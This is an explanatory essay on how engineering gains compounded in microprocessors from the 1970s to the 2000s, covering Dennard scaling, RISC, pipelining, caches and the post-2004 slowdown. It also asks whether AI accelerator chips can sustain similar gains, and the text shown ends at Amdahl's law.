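# Compounding engineering gains in microprocessors since the 1970s, and whether AI chips will repeat them

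## What "faster" means for a processor, and what language models need from one

A microprocessor is a complete computer processor on one small piece of silicon. Since the first ones went on sale in the early 1970s, engineers have made them many thousands of times faster through a long series of mostly modest improvements whose effects multiplied. Most of the computing for artificial intelligence is now done by a different family of chips, graphics processors and their relatives. These chips, which train and run large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), have also become faster very quickly. Whether that can go on for decades, as it did for microprocessors, depends partly on what "faster" means.

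### Inside the chip

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. A modern processor contains billions of them, connected into circuits that store and combine numbers. A clock signal keeps the circuits in step by ticking at a steady rate, often a few billion times a second (3 gigahertz is three billion ticks a second). An instruction is a command to do one basic operation, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. A core is a unit that works through its own stream of instructions, and most processors now have several.

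A general-purpose processor, or CPU, uses much of its silicon to run a stream of varied instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU) was originally a chip for drawing images, which requires the same small calculation for each of the millions of pixels on a screen. It therefore has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. An accelerator is a chip for a narrow class of work. The accelerators that matter for language models are GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

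The usual measure of arithmetic speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A chip's peak speed is the number of arithmetic units times the operations each completes per clock tick times the ticks per second. Multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers (matrices) takes 64 multiplications, each with an addition. In 2017 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, gave its GPUs a special circuit that does all 64 pairs, or 128 operations, in one tick, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. An imaginary chip with 1,000 such circuits and a clock of 1.5 gigahertz would have a peak of 192 trillion operations per second, or 192 TFLOP/s. Doubling either the number of circuits or the clock speed would double the peak, and doubling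 both would quadruple it.

### How modest gains multiply

Engineering gains compound when they multiply one another. Suppose that over two years a design team fits 40 percent more arithmetic units on a chip, raises the clock speed by 20 percent, and cuts idle time so that each unit finishes 25 percent more work per tick. Each gain applies to a chip that the others have already sped up, so the chip becomes 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 2.1 times as fast. Adding the percentages would give only 1.85 times. Five such rounds over ten years would make the chip 2.1⁵, or about 41, times as fast, compared with about 5 times if the gains merely added up.

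Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that "a 2x here and a 2x there" can turn into 100x (Sequoia Capital podcast page, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*). Reaching 100x takes between six and seven doublings (six make 64x, seven make 128x), and they have to be independent of one another. For example, doubling a chip's arithmetic speed doesn't help a program that spends its time waiting for data.

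Because compounding growth is hard to judge by eye, people often quote a doubling time, the time in which a quantity doubles at its current growth rate. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, its doubling time in years is

ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Researchers who measure chips usually fit a curve of the form α·e^(β*t*) to speeds from different years *t*. The yearly growth is then e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. One of the growth rates in Del Sozzo and colleagues, 68.7 percent a year, serves as a check: β is 0.523, and 0.693 / 0.523 comes to a little over 1.3 years, in line with their figure of 1.32.

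| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6× | 6.7× |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 9.3× | 87× |
| 41% | 2 years | 32× | about 1,000× |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 58× | about 3,300× |
| 100% | 1 year | about 1,000× | about 1,000,000× |

The 41 percent row corresponds to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Differences in the annual rate compound. A processor line that improves 50 percent a year leads one that improves 25 percent a year by a factor of 1.2 after one year and nearly 40 after twenty.

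Some improvements multiply earlier ones but cannot continue indefinitely. These one-off gains come from a source with a floor or a ceiling, such as the number of bits a chip uses to hold a number. A chip can use 32 bits (FP32), 16 (FP16), 8 (FP8) or 4 (FP4), and fewer bits make the number less precise but reduce the work. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which gives a speedup of about eight times. Two more halvings would leave one bit per number, which cannot be halved again.

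While it lasts, a one-off gain is hard to tell from a renewable one. An eightfold gain spread over ten years adds about 23 percent a year. Combined with a steady 25 percent from other sources, it produces growth of 54 percent a year and a doubling time of 1.6 years. When the one-off gain ends, growth falls back to 25 percent and the doubling time lengthens to 3.1 years. A smooth curve through the first ten years would not show this slowdown coming, so one has to look at where the gains came from.

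### Several measures that share a name

Manufacturers advertise speed per chip, which is ambiguous in two ways. First, it depends on the number format. A chip that does 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 2,000 in FP8 handles 16,000 trillion bits per second in both. Multiplying operations per second by the bits in each number gives bit-operations per second, which lets chips with different formats be compared on equal terms. Second, a "chip" can contain more than one die, or piece of silicon. Since 2024, Nvidia's leading datacenter GPUs have joined two large dies in one package, and Del Sozzo and colleagues count the pair as a single GPU. That is reasonable for someone who buys GPUs by the unit, but it means that some of the growth in speed per chip comes from using more silicon.

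Price-performance is speed per dollar of purchase price, which adjusts for chips that are faster because they are bigger and more expensive. Energy efficiency is computing work per joule or, equivalently, speed per watt, since a watt is one joule per second. Measured power use is rarely available for every chip in a long series, so analysts often use each chip's rated thermal design power instead. According to a textbook that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite, this rating is often about two-thirds of peak power draw.

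None of these figures covers a whole system, which also includes memory, networking and cooling. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recommend dividing realistic performance by total cost of ownership (the cost of buying and running the equipment), average power or carbon emissions. They reason that a datacenter has limited power and space, so a fast chip that exceeds either limit is of little use.

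A hypothetical pair of chips shows how much the measures can differ. Chip B, the successor to chip A, has two of A's arithmetic dies in one package and the same memory as A.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, FP16 | 1,000 TFLOP/s | 2,000 TFLOP/s |
| Price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Power | 500 watts | 1,000 watts |
| Peak speed per dollar | 0.05 TFLOP/s | 0.05 TFLOP/s |
| Peak speed per watt | 2 TFLOP/s | 2 TFLOP/s |
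| Memory bandwidth | 2 terabytes/s | 2 terabytes/s |

B is twice as fast as A per chip but no faster per dollar or per watt, so "twice as fast" and "no progress" could both be accurate descriptions of it. A company with a fixed budget or a fixed electricity supply can do no more peak arithmetic with B than with A. B may still be worth having, because a given job needs half as many chips and so fewer connections between them.

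All the speeds in the table are peaks. Programs run slower than this, and the fraction of the peak they achieve is the chip's utilisation. Long-run studies tend to use peaks anyway. Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge that real programs may not reach peak speeds, but use them because no single test program has run on every GPU since 2007 and because peaks let them track arithmetic and memory separately.

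### What running a language model consists of

A language model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. Training sets the weights, and running the finished model, called inference, leaves them unchanged. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token separately. At the end, the model produces scores for the possible next tokens, and the software picks one.

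Almost all of this is matrix multiplication. In the feed-forward network, for example, the chip multiplies a token's list of numbers by a large matrix of weights, using each weight in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs roughly 140 billion operations per token, not counting comparisons between tokens. A chip with thousands of identical arithmetic units is well suited to this repetitive arithmetic.

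The weights also have to reach those units. The fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits is far too small to hold a large model, so the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion, takes up 350 gigabytes, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). To generate each new token, the processor has to move all the weights from this memory to the arithmetic units, according to *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing models and chips together. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the load by using only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion for each token.

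Inference has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so each weight it fetches serves many tokens. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores some intermediate results for every earlier token in the key-value cache and reads them at each step. The cache grows with the conversation. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh put it at 1.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes after 128,000. Training resembles prefill more than decode, since the chip processes long stretches of text in parallel, but it must also work backwards through the layers to adjust the weights.

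One pass takes as long as the arithmetic or the memory reading, whichever is longer, according to a lecture by the engineer Reiner Pope that Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026) condenses into flashcards. On chip A, with one user and a 70-billion-weight model, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.14 milliseconds. Reading the model's 140 gigabytes of weights at 2 terabytes per second takes 70 milliseconds, so the chip can produce about 14 tokens a second. Chip B halves the arithmetic to 0.07 milliseconds, but the reading still takes 70, so the user sees no difference.

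This case is deliberately extreme. Operators normally process many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. Measurements are needed to determine how far memory bandwidth limits real services.

Large models also don't fit in the memory of a single chip, so engineers divide the weights among several chips, which have to exchange partial results as each token passes through the layers. Google Cloud's programming guide *Scale a model on TPUs* warns that once this communication takes longer than the computation, the model "cannot scale well", meaning that more chips add little speed. Ma and Patterson argue that during decode the delay before a message arrives matters more than the number of bytes the link can carry per second, because the messages are often small and frequent. A language model thus needs a balance of arithmetic, memory and communication,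 and a chip that doubles only one of them may not run the model faster.

### The question in dispute

Experts disagree about whether accelerators will repeat the microprocessor's history, in which one improvement multiplied another for decades. Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally expects engineers to keep finding new ways to make AI chips faster and sees the gains so far as only the beginning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing*. Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that recent gains came from one-off features, such as lower-precision number formats, and that almost nothing of that kind remains.

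The two sides disagree about whether engineers can replace each source of improvement as it runs out, and about what sets the limit now. In a 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, stressed the physical demands of moving data to and from memory, while Dan Fu of the computing company Together AI stressed the performance that software leaves unused in today's chips. The two sides also dispute how close chips are to physical limits and how much money each further step will take. Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Dally's claim concerns the speed of a single chip, while Dettmers says that GPUs reached their maximum performance per cost around 2018.

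## How microprocessors became faster from 1971 to the early 2000s

The Intel 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, went on sale in November 1971. It had 2,300 transistors, carried out 60,000 instructions a second and drew half a watt. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), a paper on a Stanford University database of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers, reports that chips on sale forty years later delivered more than four million times the 4004's performance. That is an average gain of about 46 percent a year. Part of the gain came from putting several cores on each chip, but mainstream chips did this only from the mid-2000s. Before then, nearly all of the improvement came from making one core run one stream of instructions faster.

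### Moore's law and the supply of transistors

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 0.74 MHz |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | 8 MHz |
| Intel 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 16 MHz |
| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 60 MHz |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 1.5 GHz |

From the 4004 to the Pentium 4, the transistor count rose about 18,000-fold in 29 years, doubling every two years. Clock speed rose about 2,000-fold, doubling every 2.6 years.

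Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, had predicted the first of these trends. In 1965 he expected transistor density to double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*). His original observation concerned the number of transistors per chip that minimizes the cost of each one, according to the web page *Computer History*. Putting more transistors on a chip spreads the cost of processing the silicon over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely, so beyond some point each working transistor costs more. Better manufacturing kept moving that point towards chips with more and cheaper transistors.

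Chips gained transistors both because transistors shrank and because chips used more silicon, as today's two-die GPUs do. *Technology Trends*, a set of lecture slides by Malaiya that draws on Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, gives growth of 35 percent a year in transistor density and 10 to 20 percent in chip area, for a combined 40 to 55 percent. The 80386 covered 103 square millimetres, and later Intel Core i7 chips covered up to 296.

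For about three decades, shrinking a transistor made it faster and cut the power it used, so chips with twice as many transistors ran faster without becoming too hot to use. Moore's law alone did not guarantee this, because it concerns only the number of transistors.

### Why smaller transistors were also faster

In the usual kind of transistor, a control electrode sits on a very thin insulating layer above the silicon. A voltage on this electrode lets current flow through the silicon underneath. To switch the transistor on or off, the circuit has to add electric charge to the electrode or remove it, which takes time and energy.

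In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report prompted by the American computing industry's power problems, presents their results.

1. The transistor's length *L*, its width *W* and the thickness *t* of its insulating layer all fall to 1/*k* of their old values. The supply voltage *V* falls to 1/*k* as well, so the electric field across the insulator, *V*/*t*, stays the same. Engineers also raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon by a factor of *k*.
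2. Capacitance *C* is the amount of charge the electrode needs per volt. It is proportional to area divided by thickness, *LW*/*t*. The area falls to 1/*k*² and the thickness to 1/*k*, so capacitance falls to 1/*k*.
3. The current *I* through the transistor is, in a simplified model, proportional to (*W*/*L*) × (1/*t*) × *V*². The ratio *W*/*L* does not change, 1/*t* rises by *k*, and *V*² falls to 1/*k*². The current therefore falls to 1/*k*.
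4. The delay is the time the current needs to deliver the charge, *CV*/*I*. That is (1/*k* × 1/*k*) ÷ 1/*k*, or 1/*k*. The transistor switches *k* times as fast.
5. The power per transistor is voltage times current, *VI*, which falls to 1/*k*².
6. Each transistor takes up 1/*k*² of its old area, so *k*² times as many fit in the same space. The power per square millimetre is *k*² × 1/*k*² = 1, unchanged.

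In practice *k* was about 1.4 for each new process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Twice as many transistors fitted on a chip, each ran 40 percent faster, and the chip drew the same power. The energy for one switching event is proportional to *CV*², so it fell to 1/*k*³, a little over a third of its old value. A square millimetre of silicon could therefore do about 2.7 times as much switching per second for the same power. Over five generations, this compounds to a factor of more than 150.

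Real chips followed Dennard's rule only loosely. Danowitz and colleagues found that manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts until feature sizes reached about 0.6 micrometres, because other chips on the circuit board used 5 volts and heat was not yet a concern. Voltage then fell roughly with the square root of feature size. By the calculation in step 6, if clock speed rises by a factor of *k* each generation and voltage stays fixed, power per square millimetre rises by a factor of *k*², which means it doubles. If voltage follows the square-root rule, power per square millimetre rises by a factor of *k*, or 40 percent.

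A separate change offset some of this extra heat. Early chips used circuits that drew current constantly, even when idle. In the mid-1980s most processor designers moved to CMOS circuits, which draw significant power only while switching, about 1 percent of the time even in a busy chip. The National Research Council estimates that this cut power by a factor of more than 30. The gain was one-off because CMOS circuits already used almost no power when idle.

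### What designers did with the transistors

The time a processor takes to run a program is the product of three quantities:

time per program = instructions per program × clock ticks per instruction × time per tick.

Faster transistors shorten the tick without any change to the design. Architects, the engineers who decide how a processor is organised, improved each of the three terms further, mostly by using more transistors. The easiest way was to widen the numbers a processor could handle at once. A chip that works on 8 bits at a time needs several instructions to add two large numbers, while a 32-bit or 64-bit chip needs one. Hennessy's 2019 lecture slides, *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, attribute about a fourfold speedup to the move from 8 to 64 bits.

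Pipelining shortens the clock tick. A simple processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, does the arithmetic and stores the result before it starts on the next instruction. A pipelined processor works like an assembly line, with a different instruction at each stage. Suppose an instruction has to pass through 100 logic gates (circuits of a few transistors that combine bits) in a row. Without pipelining, the tick has to last 100 gate delays. With five equal stages it lasts only 20, so the clock can run five times as fast while the chip still finishes one instruction per tick. Each instruction takes as long as before, but five are in progress at once.

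The 80386 had two pipeline stages, and a late version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. According to the National Research Council, a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 in 2003–2004. Having fewer gate delays per cycle made clocks roughly four times as fast, in addition to the gains from faster transistors.

A faster clock is of little use if the processor has to wait for data, and main memory improved much more slowly than processors. According to Malaiya's slides, response time improved over the long run by 30 to 80 times for processors but only 6 to 8 times for memory and disks. To reduce the waiting, designers added caches, which are small, fast memories on or near the processor that hold recently used data and instructions. If main memory takes 100 ticks to deliver data, a cache takes one, and the cache holds the required item 97 percent of the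 time, the average access takes 1 + 0.03 × 100 = 4 ticks instead of 100. If the clock speed doubles, main memory takes 200 ticks and the average rises to 7. To bring it back to 4, designers have to halve the share of accesses that miss the cache. By a rule of thumb that Danowitz and colleagues use, this takes a cache four times as large. For this reason, designers used much of the growing supply of transistors for caches.

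Simplifying instruction sets, the lists of commands that processors can execute, gave the clearest measured gain. In the 1970s, designers competed by adding increasingly complex instructions, which processors carried out using small internal programs. Measurements then cast doubt on the value of this complexity. John Cocke's group at IBM changed its compilers, which translate human-written code into instructions, to use only a simple subset of the IBM 360's instructions, and programs ran up to three times as fast. On a VAX computer made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), 20 percent of the instructions accounted for 60 percent of the internal code but only 0.2 percent of the running time.

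Reduced instruction set computers (RISC) dropped the elaborate commands. Small groups of graduate students built early examples in 1982 and 1983, working with Patterson at Berkeley and Hennessy at Stanford. Simple instructions were easy to pipeline, and the fast memory that had held the internal programs could be used as a cache. DEC engineers later compared the two approaches in similar technology and found that the complex design ran about 75 percent as many instructions per program but took five to six times as many ticks for each. By the formula above, RISC was about four times as fast (0.75 × 5 to 6). Hennessy and Patterson are judging their own invention when they credit RISC with so much, but the comparison came from DEC, which had sold complex machines.

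Intel and AMD could not abandon their complex instruction set, because PC software depended on it. With design teams of 500 people, they built chips that translated each complex instruction into simple internal ones as the program ran. Once chips had tens of millions of transistors, the translation circuits took up a negligible share of the chip. After that, RISC processors had no general speed advantage, so each line of chips could get the fourfold gain only once.

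After pipelining had brought processors close to one instruction per clock tick, designers built several pipelines side by side so that a chip could start two, and later four or more, instructions at once. The hard part was finding instructions that did not depend on one another's results. Intel and Hewlett-Packard designed the Itanium processor to leave this work to the compiler, which packed several operations into each instruction. Itanium ran regular numerical programs well but ordinary programs poorly, because the compiler could not predict their delays or which branches they would take. Buyers instead chose chips that found independent instructions while the program ran.

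Such chips also run instructions out of order. If one instruction is waiting 200 ticks for data from main memory, the processor looks ahead in the program for others that don't need that data, runs them, and puts the results back in the original order. This requires large circuits to track which results are ready and which instructions depend on them, and the circuits grow quickly as the processor looks further ahead.

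When a processor looks ahead in a program, it encounters branches, the points where the program chooses between two paths. About a quarter of the instructions a program executes are branches, and the processor often reaches one before it has the data that determines which path to take. It uses branch prediction to guess the path from the program's past behaviour, then continues as if the guess were right. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work it did on that path.

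Branch prediction must be much more accurate when a processor works on more instructions at once. A processor with a 15-stage pipeline that starts one instruction per tick has about four unresolved branches at any time. If it guesses each correctly 98.7 percent of the time, all four are right about 95 percent of the time (0.987⁴). A processor that starts four instructions per tick may have 60 instructions and 15 branches in progress. Hennessy and Patterson calculate that it needs 99.3 percent accuracy to keep wasted work to 10 percent, since 0.993¹⁵ is about 0.9. They add that few general-purpose programs have branches that predictable.

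According to Hennessy's slides, overlapping instructions and running them in parallel gave a combined gain of 10 to 20 times. Processors went from taking 4 to 10 ticks per instruction to finishing, at best, more than four instructions per tick. *CPU Performance*, a 1994 magazine article, points out that mainframe computers had pioneered all of the main techniques, including issuing several instructions per tick. Microprocessor designers could adopt these proven methods one by one as chips gained enough transistors to implement them.

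### How fast performance grew

Analysts compare processors across decades by measuring how quickly each one runs standard programs, which since the late 1980s have usually been the SPEC benchmarks. They usually express the results relative to the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from the late 1970s. On this basis, Hennessy and Patterson divide the period into two eras, with the boundary at about 1986. Performance grew 22 percent a year in the era of complex instruction sets and 52 percent a year once RISC designs arrived. The 2012 edition of their textbook, *Computer Architecture*, reports that growth above 50 percent lasted 17 years. Other accounts often give the rate before 1986 as 25 percent.

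| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Cumulative speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | 4.9× |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | about 1,200× |
| 1978–2003 | 42% (average) | 2 years | about 6,000× |

Using 25 percent for the early years raises the total to about 7,400. The last row matches the pace of Moore's law, although speed and transistor counts need not grow together, and they grew at different rates within each era.

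*CPU Performance* finds a 111-fold gain between the VAX of 1978 and a DEC workstation of 1993. Hennessy and Patterson's rates imply a similar gain, 92-fold, over the same 15 years. The break in 1986 is less sharp for Intel's chips. Microprocessor Report (1995), an industry newsletter, put their improvement at about 40 percent a year from the 8088, sold from 1979, to the 486, sold from 1989, and at 50 percent a year after that. Part of the apparent jump in 1986 may therefore reflect a change in which companies made the fastest chips.

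Clock speed supplied most of the later gain. It rose by almost 40 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, or about 300-fold, while work per tick rose only about fourfold. Architects put great effort into caches, parallel pipelines and prediction, but much of it went into stopping the work per tick from falling. As the clock sped up, main memory fell further behind, and a shorter tick left room for less work.

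Growth at this pace began before the microprocessor. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), the economist William Nordhaus estimates that computer power grew by close to 50 percent a year between 1940 and 2002, as computers moved from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. His figures account for cost, so they are not directly comparable with speed per chip. But they show that rapid growth continued as one technology replaced another, which supports the expectation that engineers will replace sources of improvement as they run out. In each case, however, a better kind of switch was available.

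### Dividing the credit between manufacturing and design

The growth rates show how much faster chips became without showing why. Danowitz and colleagues separated the causes by estimating how fast each old processor would run if a modern factory made it. Their yardstick for manufacturing was the delay of an inverter, the simplest logic gate, when it drives four copies of itself. This delay depends on the transistors and hardly at all on the processor's design, and technology papers often report it. If gates in a newer technology are ten times as fast, the researchers assume that an old design could run ten times as fast:

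performance in new technology = measured performance × (old gate delay ÷ new gate delay).

Any advantage a newer chip still has after this correction must come from its design or its software. For measured performance, they used the SPEC 2006 suite, converting older scores using machines that had run two versions of the suite. They also enlarged the old chips' caches, quadrupling them for every doubling of clock speed, so that main memory would not hold the chips back. They ignored delays in the wires between transistors, which shrink little or not at all as chips get smaller. This choice, which they call slightly optimistic, somewhat overstates manufacturing's contribution.

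The paper concludes that faster transistors and better design "each contribute nearly the same amount" to the gains. It attributes a hundredfold improvement since the 80386 to design and software together. It also notes that if clocks had only kept pace with gate speed, processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 megahertz, roughly 30 times the 80386's original 16 megahertz. On these figures, manufacturing contributed a factor of about 30 and design, including software, a factor of about 100, which multiply to a total gain near 3,000. The two contributions are therefore only roughly equal, and design's is larger.

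Some of the hundredfold gain came from software. Microprocessor Report estimated that better compilers added 5 to 10 percent a year to the speed of Intel's chips, which would compound to a 2.3- to 5-fold gain over 17 years. Benchmarks can also mislead, as when scores on Libquantum, a program in the SPEC suite, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because compiler writers found a way to optimise its central loop.

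A simpler method gives less stable answers. It attributes the 22 percent a year growth before 1986 to manufacturing alone, extends that rate to 2003, and credits the rest of the improvement to design. The result is a gain of 29 times (1.22¹⁷) from manufacturing and about 42 times from design. If the starting rate were 35 percent, the gain from design would fall to between 7 and 8 times. The database method avoids this problem because it measures gate speed directly instead of assuming a trend.

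Its weakness is that it counts faster transistors as a manufacturing gain but not additional ones. The caches, extra pipelines and prediction circuits that made up the design half all needed transistors that manufacturing supplied. Engineers at Intel described the relationship with Pollack's rule, which says that performance grows with the square root of a design's complexity, so doubling the transistors gives about 40 percent more speed. (The National Research Council rounds this to 50.) Danowitz and colleagues fitted curves to their own data and found that performance rose with transistor count to the power 0.37, or about 29 percent per doubling. On that estimate, if transistor counts doubled every two years, a design team that used the new transistors with average skill would gain about 14 percent a year, but only while the doubling continued.

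### Many steps, paid for by shrinking

Design improvements also increased energy use. The National Research Council cites a comparison of Intel's i486, from 1989, with the Pentium 4, adjusted as if both had been made with the same manufacturing process. The Pentium 4 was about six times as fast but drew 23 times the power, so it used roughly four times as much energy per instruction. It also had 35 times as many transistors, and would have been about 35 times as large if made with the i486's original process. No company could have made or cooled such a chip for an ordinary computer in 1989, but eleven years of shrinking transistors made it a consumer product.

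For this reason, it is hard to treat the microprocessor's gains as independent improvements that happened to multiply. Every two or three years, Dennard scaling gave designers more transistors and energy to work with, and their ideas were ways to use them. Without the design work, a shrunken 80386 would have been about 30 times as fast as the original, instead of about 3,000 times. Most of the hundredfold gain from design also depended on the shrinking. The exceptions were the gains from compilers and simpler instruction sets, which made better use of the transistors already there.

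Shrinking transistors took a succession of inventions. Wikipedia's article *Moore's law* lists, among others, the integrated circuit of Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, Frank Wanlass's CMOS process of 1963 and Dennard's single-transistor memory cell of 1967. Later chips needed more layers of metal wiring to connect their growing number of parts, and then new insulating materials to limit the charge those wires absorbed. Unlike most of the architects' inventions, these all served the same repeatable operation. From 1985 to 2004 manufacturers went through about eight shrinks, from 1.5 micrometres to 90 nanometres, and each brought roughly the same benefits as the last.

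Several large gains, including those from CMOS, RISC and the move to wider numbers, could happen only once. Their effects were spread over years and across companies while transistors kept shrinking, so performance grew smoothly even as each gain ran out. Increasing power consumption was another one-time gain. The 80386 drew about 2 watts, and by the early 2000s the fastest processors were approaching 130, which the National Research Council gives as the physical limit for air cooling. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that techniques such as switching off the clock in idle parts of a chip had by then cut power to about an eighth of what a scaled-up 80386 would have used. Even so, power per square millimetre rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. Designers had been running clocks faster than Dennard's rule allowed, which produced more heat, and there was little room left for further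 increases.

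## Why single-processor gains slowed after about 2004

In May 2004 Intel cancelled its latest single-core project to concentrate on chips with several cores, as the programmer Jeff Preshing recounts in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*. Clock speeds rose almost 40 percent a year from 1986 to 2003 and have risen less than 2 percent a year since.

Thompson (2020), an innovation researcher at MIT, illustrates the slowdown by extrapolating the earlier growth in clock speeds. They rose from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002, or about 32 percent a year. Had that continued, a processor in 2018 would have run at about 270 gigahertz, but the actual one had six cores at 4 gigahertz.

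### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard scaling requires the supply voltage to fall in proportion to a transistor's dimensions. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on, so the threshold has to fall too.

An "off" transistor holds electrons back with an energy barrier, and the threshold voltage measures the barrier's height. But electrons at any given temperature have a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over. The resulting leakage current is

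*I*leak = *I*₀ × e^(−*V*t / (1.3 × *kT*/*q*)),

where *V*t is the threshold voltage, *I*₀ is a constant for a given width of transistor, and *kT*/*q* is the thermal energy of an electron expressed as a voltage (about 26 millivolts at room temperature). The factor 1.3 allows for the electrode's imperfect control over the barrier. The National Research Council gives a rule of thumb: leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold.

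Threshold voltages were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage is too small to matter. Three shrinks by Dennard's rule would lower the threshold to about 290 millivolts and multiply the leakage by about 100,000. Manufacturers could tolerate the first few reductions because leakage started from almost nothing. By the 90-nanometre process node, leakage was adding noticeably to the chip's total power, so they nearly stopped lowering the threshold. They then had to keep the supply voltage up as well, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two voltages.

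Chilling the chip would reduce leakage, but for most computers refrigeration costs more than it saves. Changing materials doesn't solve the problem either, since any switch that works by raising and lowering an energy barrier leaks in the same way. The National Research Council cites a study of transistors made from exotic high-performance materials. The best of these transistors offered only about a twofold improvement at equal power.

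### What a fixed voltage does to a chip's power

The power a chip draws is approximately

power = *a* × *C* × *V*² × *f* + *V* × *I*leak.

*C* is the capacitance of all the chip's circuits, *a* is the fraction of them that switch in each clock tick, *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. The first term is switching power and the second is leakage power.

A hypothetical chip with *a* × *C* equal to 25 nanofarads, a 1.2-volt supply and a 2.8-gigahertz clock uses 25 × 1.2² × 2.8, or 101 watts, for switching. If 25 amperes leak through its transistors, that adds 30 watts. The total of 131 watts is about as much as air cooling can handle.

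The next process node makes every dimension 1.4 times smaller. A chip of the same area holds twice as many transistors, each with 1/1.4 of the old capacitance, so the total capacitance rises by a factor of 1.4. The transistors also switch 1.4 times as fast.

| | Before the shrink | After, voltage falls | After, voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* × *C* | 25 nF | 35 nF | 35 nF |
| Supply voltage | 1.2 V | 0.86 V | 1.2 V |
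| Clock | 2.8 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 3.9 GHz |
| Switching power | 101 W | 101 W | 197 W |

With the voltage fixed, the chip draws nearly twice the power in the same area, before counting leakage. To get back to about 100 watts, its designers can slow the clock to 2 gigahertz, or keep it at 3.9 and switch off half the chip. Either way, the chip does about 1.4 times the work of its predecessor, instead of the 2.8 times that Dennard scaling would have given. Over five generations, that compounds to a little over 5 times, compared with more than 150 times under Dennard scaling.

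Many designers lowered the voltage slightly at each node and accepted slower transistors, which recovered some of the loss. Shrinking transistors therefore still made chips more efficient, but by much less with each node than before.

### Little parallelism left to find

Designers could still use their extra transistors to make one core do more per clock cycle, but this had always been an inefficient use of power. In the National Research Council's comparison of the i486 with the Pentium 4, power rose in proportion to performance^1.73, so doubling a core's speed through design alone would take 3.3 times the power. Processors could accommodate that increase while Dennard scaling kept reducing the energy per operation and their power limits had room to rise, but by the early 2000s neither condition held.

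The extra power brought smaller and smaller gains in performance, because finding more instructions to run at once meant predicting more branches, and wrong predictions waste energy. When Lu Peng and Ying Zhang of Louisiana State University ran standard test programs on an Intel Core i7, an average of 19 percent of the instructions were wasted.

The 1.73 rule also explains the appeal of several modest cores. A core that uses half the power runs at about 67 percent of the original speed, so two of them do 34 percent more work than one big core for the same power. But the National Research Council estimates that simplifying cores can cut the energy per instruction by at most a factor of 10 compared with chips such as the Pentium 4.

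### Amdahl's law

Until then, programs had sped up whenever their owners bought a new computer. With several cores, someone has to divide the program into parts that can run side by side, and some steps can't be divided because each needs the result of the one before. Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If a fraction *s* of a program's running time consists of such sequential steps, then with *n* cores

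speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

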